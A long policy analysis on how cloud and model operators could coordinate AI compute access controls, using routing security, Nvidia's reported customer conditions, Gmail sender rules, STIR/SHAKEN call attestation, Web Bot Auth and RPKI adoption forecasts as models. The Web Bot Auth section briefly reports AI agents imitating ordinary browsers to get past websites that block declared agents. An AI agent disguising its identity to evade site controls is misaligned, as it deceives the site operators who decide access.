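In a voluntary code, operators agree on a minimum standard and publish who has accepted it. A code can make good practice visible to customers and turn a vague expectation into a list of tasks. MANRS, a voluntary code for routing security, had 588 members at the end of 2020 and has more than doubled since, but nearly all of the internet's networks still have not joined.

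MANRS probably attracts operators that were already careful, so it's hard to measure what membership changes. Of the 250 providers with missing sender-address checks in the 2020 study, only 16 were members. Lone and colleagues found this encouraging but did not estimate an effect because they had too few test results from networks that do check. Another weakness is that MANRS may not require members to check sender addresses. Lone and colleagues described checking as a commitment that members make, but according to Wang and colleagues, MANRS only recommends it.

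AI companies have signed two codes this autumn. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

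The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to have an internal team, an auditor and a timetable for its technical controls by the end of December, and minimum internal standards by the end of January. The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish.

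This is fairly quick progress for a voluntary agreement, but the accord mainly covers how models behave and sets no rule on who may rent chips or buy access. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud companies, did not sign. If a code on customer verification had the same members, a customer they refused could go to either company.

The other code is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, did not sign, nor did the United States or China. The alerts could help with access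 control if the signatories extended them to cover fraudulent customers.

In the threshold model, a code works if membership brings customers or if members give one another something useful. It does little about an operator that stays out and profits from serving the customers that members turn away, and such an operator is also the least likely to sign.

### Conditions set by a supplier or a large buyer

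A supplier can refuse to sell to operators that don't apply a control, which can be a severe penalty for those with no other source. Nvidia reportedly used this power shortly before the US remote-access rule took effect. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The report cited five unnamed people, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The condition reportedly applied worldwide, but only to new contracts.

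To comply, an operator has to know which of its customers are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that operators now have to track how much of their business comes from these customers. A few conversations with sales staff may therefore have prompted more customer verification than many notices would have.

Nvidia's sales staff gave the condition verbally, and no public document defines "Chinese company" or says how to measure the share. In *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the condition as a revenue threshold, while the Financial Times account refers to services sold. If Chinese customers rent 40% of an operator's chips and pay twice as much per chip as everyone else, they provide 57% of its revenue. The operator would then pass if Nvidia counts chips but fail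 if it counts revenue.

A limit on the share is also very loose for large operators. An operator with 100,000 H100 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the threshold in the US rule. An operator above the limit could also comply by growing. If it rents 60,000 chips to Chinese customers and 40,000 to others, it can add about 22,500 chips for non-Chinese customers and keep every Chinese customer.

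Operators cannot always grow in this way. Sputnik's *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Russian state media summary of the Financial Times report, quotes a Singapore group that said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States and expected strict enforcement to hurt its business. The summary also reports that a rack-scale set of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market in October and about $2.8 million in China. A seller could make around $2.2 million on each set, before the cost of smuggling, so some operators may risk losing their supply.

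Exempting existing contracts from a stricter rule gives customers who expect the rule a reason to sign early. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that by 12 November, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new American restrictions. A condition that takes effect without warning avoids such a rush but leaves operators no time to prepare.

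A supplier such as Nvidia also has mixed motives, because it earns money from every chip it sells, whoever ends up using it. Nvidia's commitment may now be firmer. Its board has set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, and the company's compliance teams will report directly to it, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But a company can change its policy again as quickly as it adopted the current one.

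Large buyers can set conditions too. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to its prospectus. A customer of that size could require a neocloud to verify its other customers. Governments could do the same when they buy cloud services. Lone and colleagues mention a similar proposal to require every network provider with a government contract to check sender addresses. Such conditions would not work on an operator with plenty of other buyers, especially if the customers it would have to refuse pay more.

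### Refusal by gatekeepers and peers

Some companies can impose a standard because others need to reach their users. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk email, which they began to apply in February 2024. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses has to prove that the messages come from the stated domain. They also have to publish a policy for messages that fail this test, offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and keep spam complaints low. Google introduced the penalties gradually, delaying some messages at first and later rejecting them.

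Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion, and that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended practices. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, with no control group. But the change is far larger than any in the trial of notices, and the senders had an obvious reason to act.

Senders can meet Google's rules without serving the rules' purpose. They can publish a policy that asks for no action on forged messages by the recipient's mail service. Google accepts this, but it leaves others to deal with the forgery. Spammers can also authenticate their own domains.

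The comparison with AI holds best for suppliers such as Nvidia, since a cloud provider needs Nvidia's chips much as a sender needs to reach Gmail's users. But Gmail loses little when it rejects an unauthenticated message, and may please its users, whereas a chip maker or cloud company that refuses a customer loses a sale. The email rules also don't depend on who the sender is or where its parent company is based, so compliance is much easier to check automatically.

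Peers can also refuse one another. In 2018 the carriers Hurricane Electric and IP Telecom stopped connecting Bitcanal, a Portuguese network that had repeatedly announced other people's addresses, and effectively removed it from the internet. Lone and colleagues also cite a carrier that began to reject invalid routes from its customers, who then corrected their records. Temporary exclusion can work too. In another study they cite, internet providers quarantined customers with vulnerable devices, and about 87% of them fixed the problem, although they could easily have left quarantine without doing so.

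If members refuse to deal with outsiders, the pressure to join increases as the scheme grows. In the example with the holdouts, suppose an outsider faces a basic penalty of 1 and loses another 0.5 for each member that refuses to deal with it. Nine operators then join, compared with one under the basic penalty alone. The tenth still stays out because it loses 5.5 in total but earns 10 from the customers the members turn away.

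Peer refusal works only on operators that need their peers. Networks have to exchange traffic, but one neocloud can do without another, and a carrier that cut off a neocloud would harm all of the neocloud's lawful customers. For AI compute, pressure is more likely to come from a company that sells to the operator or buys from it.

### Free tools and defaults

Free tools reduce the cost of joining. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, issues free certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, using software that takes only a few commands to install. By 2020 it was serving over 180 million websites, according to Lone and colleagues. Major web browsers had also started to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, which gave website owners a reason to adopt encryption. We can't determine from the total how much the free certificates and the browser warnings each contributed.

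Defaults go further because they require no action from the operator. A router maker could ship its products with sender-address checks already on. In the trial's survey, 36% of respondents wanted routers to make these checks easier to configure. But the right settings depend on each network's routes, and a mistake can cut off paying customers. Lone and colleagues doubted that providers would trust an automated tool to configure the checks unless major companies had tested and backed it.

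Devices also differ in what they do by default. Home routers that let several computers share one internet address normally rewrite the sender's address, which should remove false ones. Luckie and colleagues found that false addresses still got out from 6.4% of the address blocks they tested behind such routers.

For AI compute, useful tools might include shared software for tracing company ownership, or billing systems that add up the total processing performance rented to each corporate group. These would help small operators most, because they can't afford to build their own. If the checks cost nothing in the first example, all ten operators would be willing to join without a penalty. But free tools would not make up for lost customers. They would change nothing in the example with the holdouts, which already leaves out the cost of the checks.

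### Legal duties

A law can impose a penalty that does not depend on anyone's commercial interest. Operators are not generally liable for false traffic that leaves their networks, which may help explain why the notices in the trial had so little effect. Lone and colleagues describe an experiment with websites that broke European privacy law, in which 76.3% of owners fixed the problem after receiving a physical letter, compared with 33.9% after an email. The researchers who ran it spent about €5,000 on postage to contact the owners of 3,997 websites. Lone and colleagues attribute the higher rates in that study partly to the legal consequences the owners faced. A letter may also be harder to overlook than an email, so the law may not account for all of the increase.

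The owners in that experiment could usually fix the problem by changing a setting, without giving up their business. A cloud provider would lose customers by complying, so it has to weigh the lost profit against the penalty and the chance of being caught. The last holdout in the earlier example earned 10 from customers that other providers refused. If inspectors would catch it one time in five, the fine has to be at least 50 for the expected penalty to match that profit. With a fine of 20, the expected penalty is only 4, so the holdout does better by breaking the law.

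Legal duties also end at a border unless the state controls something that foreign operators need. The American mandate for caller authentication and China's route-signing campaign mainly apply to operators that their own governments can reach. The US remote-access rule reaches further by turning a supplier's condition into a legal duty, but it will weaken if other countries' chips improve.

### Combining the means

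Operators have different reasons for not acting, so a scheme needs different ways to secure each duty. Carriers and exchanges don't usually lose customers by signing routes or rejecting invalid ones, so free tools, training and conditions in government contracts may be enough for many of them. Model sellers have some interest in exchanging warnings, which a voluntary code can organise. Cloud providers lose business when they refuse customers who want to rent chips, so refusal has to be required by law or by a supplier's conditions from the beginning.

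The required penalty is smaller if the agreement takes effect only once all ten operators have signed. An operator that declines then keeps the 1 it already earns from these customers, but doesn't gain the other nine operators' share, because they haven't turned the customers away yet. A penalty slightly above 1 is therefore enough to persuade every operator to sign, whereas the last holdout in the earlier example had to face a penalty of 10.

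Any one operator can then block the whole agreement, and an operator that does most of its business with the refused customers has a strong reason to. If the agreement took effect after eight signatures, no single operator could block it, but the two left outside could earn 5 each. The government or supplier behind the scheme would then need a penalty of at least 5 to get the first of them to join, and at least 10 to get the last.

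## Passing a verified identity from one operator to the next

Even if every cloud provider joins an agreement, they don't automatically learn who a reseller's clients are. A provider can repeat the reseller's checks, but this takes time and reveals the reseller's client list to a possible competitor. Or it can rely on an attestation, a signed statement that one operator makes about a customer or a piece of traffic and another operator acts on.

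American telephone carriers have used attestations on a large scale since 2021. Their caller authentication system, STIR/SHAKEN, is meant to stop callers from displaying numbers they have no right to use. It is the fullest test so far of whether operators can rely on one another's checks, because the law requires it, it involves thousands of companies, and many of them sell through resellers.

### How one carrier vouches for a call

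Suppose a dental clinic calls a patient. The clinic's carrier recognises the account and confirms that it assigned the clinic the number the patient will see. It writes a short record containing that number, its own name and one of three letters, signs the record with a private key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. Other carriers pass the message along. The patient's carrier follows a link in the message to the matching public key and uses it to check that nobody has altered the record. It can then use the letter to help decide whether to deliver the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

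The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, gives the conditions for each letter:

| Level | Did the signer put the call on the network? | Does it know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not | No | No |

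Carriers mainly give level C to calls that come from elsewhere, such as a foreign network. None of the levels means that the caller is honest, and a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can properly receive an A.

To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved companies. To get one, it shows the company a token, which the system's administrator issues under rules set by an industry body called the Governance Authority. Certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its token cannot renew its certificate and eventually cannot sign calls. A carrier may hire another company to do the signing, but it has to choose the level itself and use its own certificate, so that the signature identifies the carrier responsible for that choice.

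### From the 2019 statute to the 2026 proposals

Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the FCC then required carriers to have the system working on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Carriers with 100,000 or fewer lines got two more years. The FCC later cut that extension to one year for small carriers that had no network of their own, because it found they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls. In 2022 and 2023 it applied the requirement to carriers that bring in foreign calls, and to the first intermediate carrier on a call's route if the call arrives unsigned.

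The statute still exempts older equipment that can't carry signatures, and FCC rules still exempt small satellite carriers and any carrier that can't obtain a token. When FCC staff reviewed the token exemption, they found 338 carriers claiming it, but 272 of them gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption. Only nine carriers claimed the satellite exemption.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed ending the token exemption and asked whether to end the satellite exemption too. It also proposed to tighten the rules on attestation levels and to require carriers to make detailed checks on any carrier that sends them calls. The FCC does not appear to have adopted these proposals yet. Since the checks would start at least 12 months after a final rule is published, they are very unlikely to become compulsory before December 2027, eight years after the statute.

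### Signatures lost on the way

The share of calls that arrived with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to TransNexus figures that the FCC quotes. It then rose to 44.5% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) and to 54.8% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest share the company has recorded.

Signed traffic is much more common between the largest carriers. TNS (2025) reports that 86% of the traffic between seven of them, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, was signed in 2024. TNS (2026) reports 85% for the same seven in 2025, but only 17.5% between smaller carriers. Calls from large carriers to small ones also tend to lose their signatures. Only 17% arrived signed in 2023, according to TNS figures relayed by GSMA (2024), the mobile operators' trade body.

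Neither the TransNexus figure nor the 86% from TNS is a national average. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and stopping robocalls, counts only calls that its customers received from other carriers. This leaves out calls between carriers that don't use its software, which may include much of the traffic between the largest carriers. The share it reports may also have risen partly because its customers changed, and the company does not explain the increase. The TNS figure leaves out every call that begins or ends with a smaller carrier. TNS also sells a service that moves small carriers off old equipment, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are behind.

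Much of the loss happens because signatures can travel only over internet-based links, and many carriers still connect through older circuit-switched equipment. A call that crosses even one circuit-switched link arrives unsigned, even if every other carrier on the route handled the signature correctly.

Small losses at each hand-over add up quickly. If each hand-over preserves the signature 90% of the time, the share that survives is

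0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66% after four. To have 95% of signatures survive four hand-overs, each one would have to preserve 98.7%. We can also work backwards from the August figure. If every call started out signed and passed through four hand-overs, a final share of 54.8% would mean that each preserved about 86%. Real routes vary in length, some calls are never signed at all, and the losses are concentrated on particular links. Replacing a few busy old links could therefore help more than a small improvement everywhere.

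A carrier that receives an unsigned call can sign it again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know the caller. The new signature shows where the call entered that carrier's network, but doesn't restore what the clinic's own carrier knew about the clinic.

TransNexus suspected in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) that some signers were deliberately using old links, which lose signatures, to "launder their identity". The FCC proposes to ban this where an internet route is available. It would also make carriers block most unsigned calls that reach them over internet links, with exceptions for emergency calls and calls from abroad. The FCC recognises that dishonest carriers may respond by giving up internet connections altogether, since calls from old networks would still get through.

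### Top attestations for bad callers

Each month TransNexus lists the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they sign. In August 2026, according to TransNexus, these ten gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed, level C to 27% and level B to almost none. In February the level A share was 83.7%, but the list may have included different carriers then, so the decline doesn't show that any of them became more careful.

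The 71% covers every call those ten carriers signed, and robocalls can be lawful, so the figure does not measure how many attestations were false. An American Bankers Association analysis cited by the FCC comes closer to measuring this. It covered 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. Strictly speaking, only the A attestations were false about the number, because a carrier that gives a B does not claim to have verified the number.

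The best-known false attestations came from Lingo Telecom, which gave level A to 3,978 calls that carried an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice and displayed a number the caller had no right to use. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

The FCC puts most of the blame on dishonest carriers and on vague standards, which leave each carrier to decide what counts as a right to use a number. It also quotes Numeracle, a company that sells caller verification, which argues that carriers can't be trusted to check callers because they earn money from call volume. Resale adds to the problem because a carrier whose customer is a reseller often knows only that reseller, and the service may be resold several more times before it reaches the caller.

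The levels still carry some information. In August, TransNexus classed 1.6% of level A calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. An A is therefore a fairly good sign on average, but a poor one from a carrier that gives As to anybody, so the receiving carrier has to consider who signed the call as well as the level. The system's designers expected carriers to build up reputations in this way, but a careless carrier's A looks the same as a careful one's unless somebody tracks each carrier's record.

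### What an attestation about an AI customer would have to say

In both the telephone system and AI resale, the company that knows the customer earns money by approving them and is often several contracts away from the company that has to decide whether to accept the call or request. AI companies have much less reason to blame old equipment, since requests to a hosted model already travel over internet links. A model host can also require resellers to label every request and refuse unlabeled ones, with less risk than a telephone carrier that might block an urgent call. Aggregators that remove their users' identities, as some did in the distillation campaigns, would then have to choose between supplying labels and losing access.

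The statement itself is harder to write. A telephone company can look up whether it assigned a number to a customer, but ownership takes research and intended use is partly a matter of trust. An AI attestation should therefore say what the reseller checked, and leave the decision to serve the customer to the host. Three levels could work here too:

| Level | What the reseller would state | What the host might do |
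|---|---|---|
| Full | The client is the end user, and the reseller has verified its legal identity, head office and ultimate parent | Serve it within the usual limits |
| Partial | The reseller has identified the client but has not traced its ownership | Limit its use and ask for evidence before raising the limit |
| Pass-through | The traffic comes from another reseller, and the signer does not know the end user | Require an attestation from the other reseller, or refuse |

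Each statement would also need the date of the check, an expiry date, and a code that stays the same for that client. Without a stable code, a host could not tell whether a client it had blocked was coming back under another label. For rented chips, the statement should include the total processing performance (TPP) and whether the client may sublet it, because the November rule covers indirect access too.

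A general assurance shouldn't be enough for a full attestation. The FCC proposes to bar carriers from giving level A based on a customer's broad promise to use only its own numbers, which is all Lingo had. The AI equivalent is a clause in which a reseller promises that none of its clients is Chinese-owned. A host should accept a full attestation only if it names the client or its code and the reseller has kept evidence that an auditor can inspect.

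The FCC also favours "delegate certificates". The company that assigned a telephone number issues a certificate for it, which a reseller can show to whichever carrier places the call. In AI, the operator or auditor that traced a company's ownership could likewise give that company a certificate to show to any seller. Sellers could then rely on the check even through a chain of resellers, because the customer would hold the proof. An honest customer would also not have to answer the same questions for every new seller.

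Attestations of this kind would not stop a customer from splitting an order among fourteen data centres, as in the earlier example. A call's signature travels along one route to one recipient, but the data centres are on separate routes and exchange no information. Each could receive a truthful attestation and still see only its own share of the order. To find the total, they would have to report the client's code and TPP to a shared register that adds up the TPP for each client.

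### Liability for a false attestation

The simplest rule is to hold the signing company responsible, since it was in the best position to check. It is harder to decide what to do about everyone who relied on the signature. The FCC wants the company that deals directly with the caller, often a reseller, to choose the level, and the carrier that places the call to sign accordingly. It asks whether that carrier should also be responsible for false levels, along with resellers in the middle and the company that assigned the number. It acknowledges the objection that a carrier might have to put an A on a call from somebody it knows nothing about.

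A cloud provider that is always liable for its resellers' mistakes will repeat all their checks, so the attestation will save no work, but one that is never liable has no reason to care which resellers are careless. The FCC is considering an intermediate standard for carriers, under which a carrier would be liable if it "knew or should have known" that another carrier was sending illegal calls through it. Under the same standard, a cloud provider could rely on a plausible attestation until it had a reason for doubt, such as a warning from another operator or a sudden request for 700 chips from a small design firm.

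The "knowledge" test in American export law already works much like this. An attestation would help an operator show that it had asked about ownership, but it would not replace a licence, and it would be of little use if the operator had ignored warnings about the reseller.

The FCC also asks whether to excuse carriers from repeating some checks on any company that holds a signing token. This would reduce costs for small carriers, but the FCC worries that carriers would know too little about their suppliers to notice a change. AI operators would face the same trade-off. They could sensibly accept someone else's proof of ownership but still watch for unusual use themselves, because the reseller may not be able to see it.

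### How a careless attester loses its standing

Losing the right to sign attestations may deter a reseller whose assets are too few for fines to work well. Suppose a reseller makes $20,000 a year from a client it should not have vouched for, and auditors have a one-in-ten chance of finding out. If it also makes $500,000 a year from honest clients and would lose all of it, the expected loss is at least $50,000, which is more than it gains by cheating. A shell company set up to serve barred clients has no honest business to lose, so it has to be stopped at the start, by checks on its owners or by a deposit that it forfeits if its attestations prove false.

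The telephone system's Governance Authority can exclude signers but has rarely done so. It told FCC staff that the only carriers whose tokens it had permanently revoked on its own initiative were those that failed to pay their fees or to report the revenue used to calculate them. It had also revoked some tokens after FCC enforcement, and had pressed other carriers to correct improper attestations and reinstated those that did. The FCC knows of no certificate issuer that the authority has suspended or removed. The FCC thinks the authority relies too much on formal complaints and may be too forgiving.

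Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. ZipDX, a company that traces illegal calls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, while the FCC's database lists nearly 11,000 carriers. The National Consumer Law Center described how scam calls from a carrier called SK Teleco kept getting through even though investigators repeatedly alerted the carriers that passed them on. Each of those carriers earned money from the traffic and would have lost the business to another carrier if it had refused.

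An AI scheme would therefore need penalties that don't depend on a competitor's willingness to act. The FCC asks whether ten business days is long enough for the Governance Authority to review evidence and act, and whether it should suspend a signer immediately in egregious cases. A host could immediately lower all of a suspected AI reseller's attestations to the pass-through level, and restore them if the reviewers find no fault. Clients with their own certificates could move to another seller and keep working during the review. The reviewers should not depend on resellers' fees or own a reseller. The Governance Authority has no conflict-of-interest policy for certificate issuers that are also carriers.

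Excluded companies will try to return under new names. Under the proposals, when a company wants to send calls to a carrier, the carrier would have to ask who owns 10% or more of the company, which of its owners' and managers' earlier businesses have been under investigation, and whether another carrier has refused or ended service to it. A cloud provider could ask resellers the same questions and learn of some earlier refusals without a central database. A reseller can lie, but the lie gives the provider clear grounds to end the contract.

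Governments can also exclude companies because of who they are, without proof of a false attestation. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that on 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US telephone numbers, to counter espionage as well as scam calls. A bar on direct access may not stop the same companies from getting numbers through a reseller.

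### Signed identities for AI agents on the web

AI agents, programs that visit websites and carry out tasks for a user, already have a signing system called Web Bot Auth. Each agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. The draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), recommends that a signature expire within 24 hours. The simplest signature covers only the name of the site and the agent's address, so anyone who copies it can reuse it on other pages of the same site until it expires. Operators can prevent most of this reuse by signing more of each request.

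A valid signature proves that the request came from the holder of a key published at that address. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent of the telephone token, so agents can join easily and nobody can expel them. The draft also gives websites no way to share their opinions of an agent, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again with a new one.

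A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), adds a card on which an agent's operator states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. An AI customer's attestation could usefully cover the same points, but someone other than the customer would need to confirm them.

Adoption is growing from a small base. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, while six imitated ordinary browsers. The *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a software vendor, now also lists Amazon's AgentCore browser as signing by default, and the network companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. In August 2026 Lumar still rated the system as niche on the open web. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, says that Google began signing in June, but Google's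 *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a test with some of its agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, cites Cloudflare as reporting that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but does not give the share that is signed. We therefore have no figure to compare with the 54.8% for telephone calls.

Agents have a reason to hide what they are. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a program lost access to between a fifth and a quarter of the websites tested when it declared itself an AI agent instead of posing as a browser. Anthropic's agent got into most of the sites that blocked the declared agent, and the study recommends signatures so that smaller operators can prove their identity too. Operators will benefit from signing only if websites treat signed agents better. According to CHEQ, Shopify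 allows signed agents more requests. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that a voluntary system does nothing about agents that don't identify themselves, so a website that wants to keep them out also has to restrict unsigned traffic.

Resellers of AI models could adopt the two-signature request that Meunier and Major describe in the draft. In it, a user's agent signs first, and a remote browser that forwards the request signs both the request and the agent's signature. If a client and its reseller did the same, the model host could check each signature separately and see that neither had been removed. The second signature shows only that the reseller forwarded the request. The draft leaves it to others to define how one party vouches for another, so the reseller would have to use a separate signed field to state who the client is and who owns it.

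## Estimating how long adoption will take

Anyone planning a shared AI access control has to estimate how long operators will take to apply it. No AI control has been in use long enough to extrapolate from, so the best evidence comes from older standards that many independent companies had to adopt. Some of these spread within months, and at least one is still far below 50% adoption after twenty years.

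### What to count and when to start the clock

ARIN is the registry that hands out internet addresses in the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) reports that 21.4% of ARIN's 39,135 commercial and individual address holders had registered for its route-signing service, RPKI, by early 2026, but records covered 48.1% of their address space. Large holders had evidently registered more often than small ones. Among government bodies, the share registered rose from 7.6% to 20.0% in a year, while the share of their address space with records rose only from 4.9% to 6.9%. Government adoption therefore appears much faster when measured by organisations than by address space.

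Registering doesn't protect anything by itself. About 15% of the 8,403 organisations registered with ARIN had not created a single record.

A third measure of adoption is the share of traffic it covers. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, found that 70.3% of the internet traffic his company observed went to addresses with valid records when only half of all routes had them, because the big content companies and consumer networks had signed their records early.

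For rented AI compute, the useful measure of adoption is the share of capacity on which providers enforce access controls. The number of signatories is easier to collect, but it can triple while that share barely changes.

The estimate depends just as much on the starting date. Engineers began work on RPKI in 2006, the regional registries issued the first certificates in 2011, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, standardised the system in 2012. Counting from those dates, route signing took 18, 13 or 12 years to reach half of all routes. The fairest comparison starts when operators could adopt a finished standard. For an AI control, that is when operators have a final text and a working method of applying it. Any years of negotiation before then have to be added to the estimate.

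### Route signing from 2012 to early 2026

There was little adoption in the first seven years. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) reports that coverage grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in the six years to April 2025, when records covered 51.5% of the IPv4 address space in use, so coverage must have been around a fifth in 2019. About a third of IPv4 routes had records by 2022, and the share passed half on 1 May 2024. In February 2026 it was 60.3%, roughly six percentage points more than a year earlier, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry.

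Validation lags behind signing. APNIC found it at only 26.6% of its measurement points overall, with 61.3% in ARIN's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. Operators sign first because signing is low-risk and well supported, and put off validation because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. Even so, invalid routes hardly spread. On 28 September 2026, a typical valid route was visible from 596 of the routers that feed two public monitoring projects, and a typical invalid route from two, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

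A low rate of validation can have such a large effect because most long-distance routes pass through a few backbone carriers. By April 2024, all but one of the largest were rejecting invalid routes, which also protected many networks that didn't check routes themselves. No cloud provider is in that position for AI compute, because a customer can rent from a neocloud without going through Amazon or Microsoft.

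Gouda and colleagues also found that, in early 2025, 49.3% of the organisations that hold addresses directly from a registry had signed at least some of them, and 44.9% had signed all of them. Nearly half of the unsigned IPv4 blocks looked easy to sign, meaning the holder already had a certificate, had not passed the block on to a customer, and did not announce any smaller piece of it separately.

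These easy blocks were very unevenly distributed. Under IPv4, 76 organisations held 40% of them, while about 28,000 organisations with one block each held 5.2% in total. If ten organisations signed their easy blocks, coverage would rise from 57.3% to 61.2% for IPv4 and from 63.4% to 75.3% for IPv6. These are increases of 3.9 and 11.9 percentage points; the study's summary gives them as 7% and 19%, which are relative to the starting level.

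Large carriers often moved from low to high coverage within a few months, but some were still well below 20% in April 2025. The slow carriers had lent much of their address space to customers. A carelessly written record could cut those customers off, so the carriers had to consult them, and under some contracts the customer had to request the record. A cloud provider that sells through resellers would have a similar problem, since it can't finish its own checks until the resellers finish theirs.

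### Forecasting the rise from 60.3% to 90%

The simplest forecast extends the last year's growth in a straight line:

(90 − 60.3) ÷ 6 = 4.95 years

Coverage would then reach 90% in early 2031. Assuming steady growth has produced an accurate forecast before. In 2023 Madory used that assumption to predict that signed routes would become the majority in about May 2024, and they did on May 1. Industry colleagues he polled in December 2023 had expected it to take longer. But he was forecasting only a year ahead, from just below the halfway point, where almost any smooth curve gives nearly the same answer.

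Growth usually slows as the willing operators run out. A logistic curve allows for this. It is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the top. On such a curve, the ratio of signed to unsigned routes grows by the same factor every year. That ratio was 54.3 ÷ 45.7 = 1.19 in February 2025 and 60.3 ÷ 39.7 = 1.52 in February 2026, so the factor is 1.28. At 90% the ratio has to be 9, which gives

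ln(9 ÷ 1.52) ÷ ln(1.28) ≈ 7.2 years

or spring 2033. Even this may be optimistic. Between 2022 and 2024 the ratio doubled from about 0.5 to 1, a factor of 1.41 a year, so growth had already slowed by more than the logistic curve allows.

Two data points are also a weak basis for any curve. A monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency, measured IPv4 coverage at 56.5% in June 2025 and 57.3% in September. In an earlier *Routing Security Update*, Gorman (2025) asked whether a plateau was coming. Coverage then rose by 2.7 points in the next quarter. At the summer's growth rate, coverage would have taken about ten years to reach 90%, compared with less than three years at the autumn's rate.

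The choice of monitor makes a similar difference. Cloudflare counted 53.9% of IPv4 routes as valid at the end of 2025, up 3.9 points in a year, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. IPinfo counted 54.0% in September 2025 and 70.3% a year later. The monitors probably include different sets of routes. The same two methods give very different answers for each:

| Monitor and latest date | Latest share | Gain in the last year | Years to 90%, straight line | Years to 90%, logistic |
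|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNIC, February 2026 | 60.3% | about 6 points | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 53.9% | 3.9 points | 9.3 | 13.1 |
| IPinfo, September 2026 | 70.3% | 16.4 points | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The last row differs from the others mainly because of what happened in China between April and July 2026.

### China's campaign

China hardly took part in route signing until the spring of 2026, when its national registry, CNNIC, began publishing records for the country's main carriers. Coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% in April to 81% in July, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* from Kentik, the network-monitoring company where Madory works.

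The number of permissions in CNNIC's records rose from 2,336 on 1 April to 95,535 on 20 July. Each permission names one block and one network. Ten networks account for about half of the increase, and five of those belong to China Mobile. One record grew from 69 permissions to 19,975. The campaign raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

Both forecasting methods assume that adoption is the sum of many small decisions, so last year's rate helps predict next year's. In China, one registry and a few carriers decided for a large part of the internet at once. Extrapolating from IPinfo's figures up to September 2025, when coverage was rising by three to four percentage points a year, would have given about 58% for September 2026, but the actual figure was 70.3%.

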